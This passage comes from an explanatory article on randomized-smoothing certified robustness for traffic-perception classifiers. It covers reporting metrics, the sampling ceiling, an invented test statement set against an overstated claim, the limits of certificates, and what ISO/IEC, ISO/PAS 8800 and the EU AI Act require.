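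The average behaves this way because the radius grows steeply when nearly all copies agree. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. A developer who wants a higher average should therefore work on images that the model already recognises easily.

Sun and colleagues tested this by building a training method that does exactly that. It discards hard images partway through training, uses the easiest remaining ones more often, and adjusts the noise to make the model more likely to misclassify images. On CIFAR-10 it achieved the highest average of the methods they compared. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for this method, for plain noise training and for CAT-RS, an earlier method that treats easy and hard images differently.

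| Training | Average radius | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

Plain noise training is the best of the three methods for a developer who needs a radius of 0.25, even though its average certified radius is by far the lowest. At a radius of 1.0 it is the worst. The newer methods have made real progress at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but the average does not show what they lose at small ones. In street scenes, they may well lose the images with distant or partly hidden people.

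Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten claimed the best results with a model of their own, and seven of those relied on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

They recommend instead publishing the distribution of the label probability p_A, estimated from about 100,000 noisy copies per image. A driving report could give the share of images on which the correct label gets at least 84.1%, 97.7% or 99.9% of the votes, which correspond to radii of about σ, 2σ and 3σ. A reader can then estimate certified accuracy for other sample sizes. If one model has the larger share at every level from 50% upwards, it is better whatever the sample size.

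They also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This compares training methods fairly, but a driving report should give the whole curve for the one model the vehicle runs.

### Spotting the sampling ceiling

In the last table, certified accuracy for the method that focuses on easy images drops from 23.0% at a radius of 1.75 to zero at 2.0. This drop comes from the sampling ceiling, which is 1.91 for σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies.

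To check a published curve, a reader can calculate σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) and see whether the curve drops at that radius. If it does, more copies would extend it. If the curve nears zero earlier, the model or the proof is the limit. With plain noise training at σ = 1.0, for example, only 2.3% of CIFAR-10 images had a radius of 2.5 or more, although the ceiling was 3.81.

If a developer reports accuracy only at widely spaced radii, such as 0, 1 and 2, and joins the points with straight lines, a sudden drop looks like a gradual decline. In a table, the same maximum radius repeated many times suggests such a drop, like the 0.73 metres in the TrajRS results.

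The calculation can also show that a reported radius is impossible. With σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, the sampled radius cannot exceed 0.80 for any image. If a report gives 1.0 with these settings, either a setting is wrong or the radius came from another method. The multiple-testing correction lowers the limit further for segmentation.

### A model statement and an overstated one

The following statement describes an invented test of a traffic-sign classifier:

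> We tested version 4.2 of the classifier on 1,000 colour images of signs, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. We drew one image at random from each of 1,000 daytime drives in Bavaria in spring 2026 and used none of these drives for training or for choosing σ. The certificates cover the smoothed classifier, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added to the cropped image on a scale from 0 to 1, before normalisation. For each image, we chose the label from 100 noisy copies and calculated an ℓ2 radius from 10,000 new ones, using the two-way formula. The failure probability is 0.1% per image, so on average at most one of the 1,000 images has a false certificate. The share of all images with the correct label and a certified radius of at least r was 86% at r = 0, 71% at 0.5, 52% at 1.0 and 27% at 1.5. The procedure returned a wrong label for 10% of images and abstained on 4%. It cannot certify a radius above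 1.60 with this number of copies. The certificates do not cover the classifier's answers on the road, because our vehicles run it once per image without added noise.

An overstated version of the same result might be:

> Our vehicles' sign recognition is certified robust to adversarial attacks up to a radius of 1.5, with 99.9% confidence, in real-world driving.

| Overstated wording | What the test supports |
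|---|---|
| "Our vehicles' sign recognition" | The certificates cover a smoothed classifier that the vehicles don't run. They also start from a cropped image, so an attack that stops the car from finding the sign is outside them. |
| "adversarial attacks" | They cover changes within the ℓ2 radius, which excludes most stickers and camera movements. |
| "up to a radius of 1.5" | Only 27% of images had a correct label and a radius this large. Spread evenly over the crop, it allows a change of about one grey level per value. |
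| "99.9% confidence" | This figure applies to the noise samples for one image, not to the chance of reading a sign correctly. |
| "real-world driving" | The images came from daytime drives in one region and one season. |

Every number in the overstated version comes from the test, so a reader can't detect the exaggeration by checking the figures alone.

### What no radius shows

A wrong prediction can have a large certified radius. A classifier that gives every image the same label gets the largest possible radius on all of them, including those it labels wrongly.

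Stability isn't desirable for every small change. Suppose a distant traffic light covers 2 × 2 pixels, and its change from green to red moves the red and green values of each pixel by 0.4. The norm of that change is √(8 × 0.16) ≈ 1.13. If a model takes the whole scene as input and returns "go" with a valid certified radius of 1.2, it will still return "go" after the light turns red. ISO/IEC accordingly considers stability a suitable criterion where the expected answer is known to be similar across the inputs.

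Certificates for test images also provide no guarantee for unusual scenes. If a kind of scene appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, that image's certificate doesn't extend to other images of the same kind, a drawback that ISO/IEC describes for all local robustness properties.

A certified radius also does not show that the vehicle acts safely. A car can recognise a stop sign correctly and still brake too late, or misread a speed limit of 50 as 40 without causing harm. The outcome also depends on what the planner does when the perception model abstains. If it treats every abstention as an obstacle, an attacker may be able to stop the car by causing abstentions, without changing any certified label.

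### What standards and regulators ask for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closest to the subject. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys methods for assessing robustness. According to Part 2, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Its headings on applicable methods list solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. Its clause on stability specifies no norm or minimum radius. A smoothing certificate can supply the three definitions the clause requires, although the certificate's proof relies on a probability estimated by sampling.

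ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers statistical methods, mentions neither randomized smoothing nor a certified radius. It proposes testing adversarial robustness empirically, by measuring the misclassification rate under attacks of a fixed maximum size. It also includes a method that estimates a lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, but recommends it only for comparing models. ISO/IEC has since registered a final draft for formal approval.

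Several of the draft's requirements would improve a smoothing report. Developers must set and justify their thresholds before the assessment and document how they chose their data. They should also reassess the network if deployment changes its arithmetic or software. Reassessment matters for smoothing because a network converted to lower precision for a car's processor is a different base model. Its votes may differ, so the old certificate no longer applies.

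For vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It describes properties that can support a safety claim but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. In its August 2024 draft, ISO explains that AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. Developers have to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable, for each project. The draft's table of contents has a heading for robust learning but none for certified robustness. Headings are weak evidence of the clauses' content, but requiring the same certified radius for every project would fit poorly with this approach.

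A certificate could still serve as evidence in such an argument. The developer would have to use a hazard analysis to explain why the certified changes matter for the vehicle, and the draft leaves that analysis to the engineering of the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 also extends ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A sign classifier that a small perturbation can mislead is a plausible example of such a design.

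The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks developers must address where appropriate, but specifies no norm, radius or method. The article doesn't apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval, but the Act requires the Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes later vehicle rules.

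None of these documents establishes whether ISO 21448 itself, UN vehicle regulations or national authorities require a certified radius, or whether any company with automated vehicles on the road publishes one.
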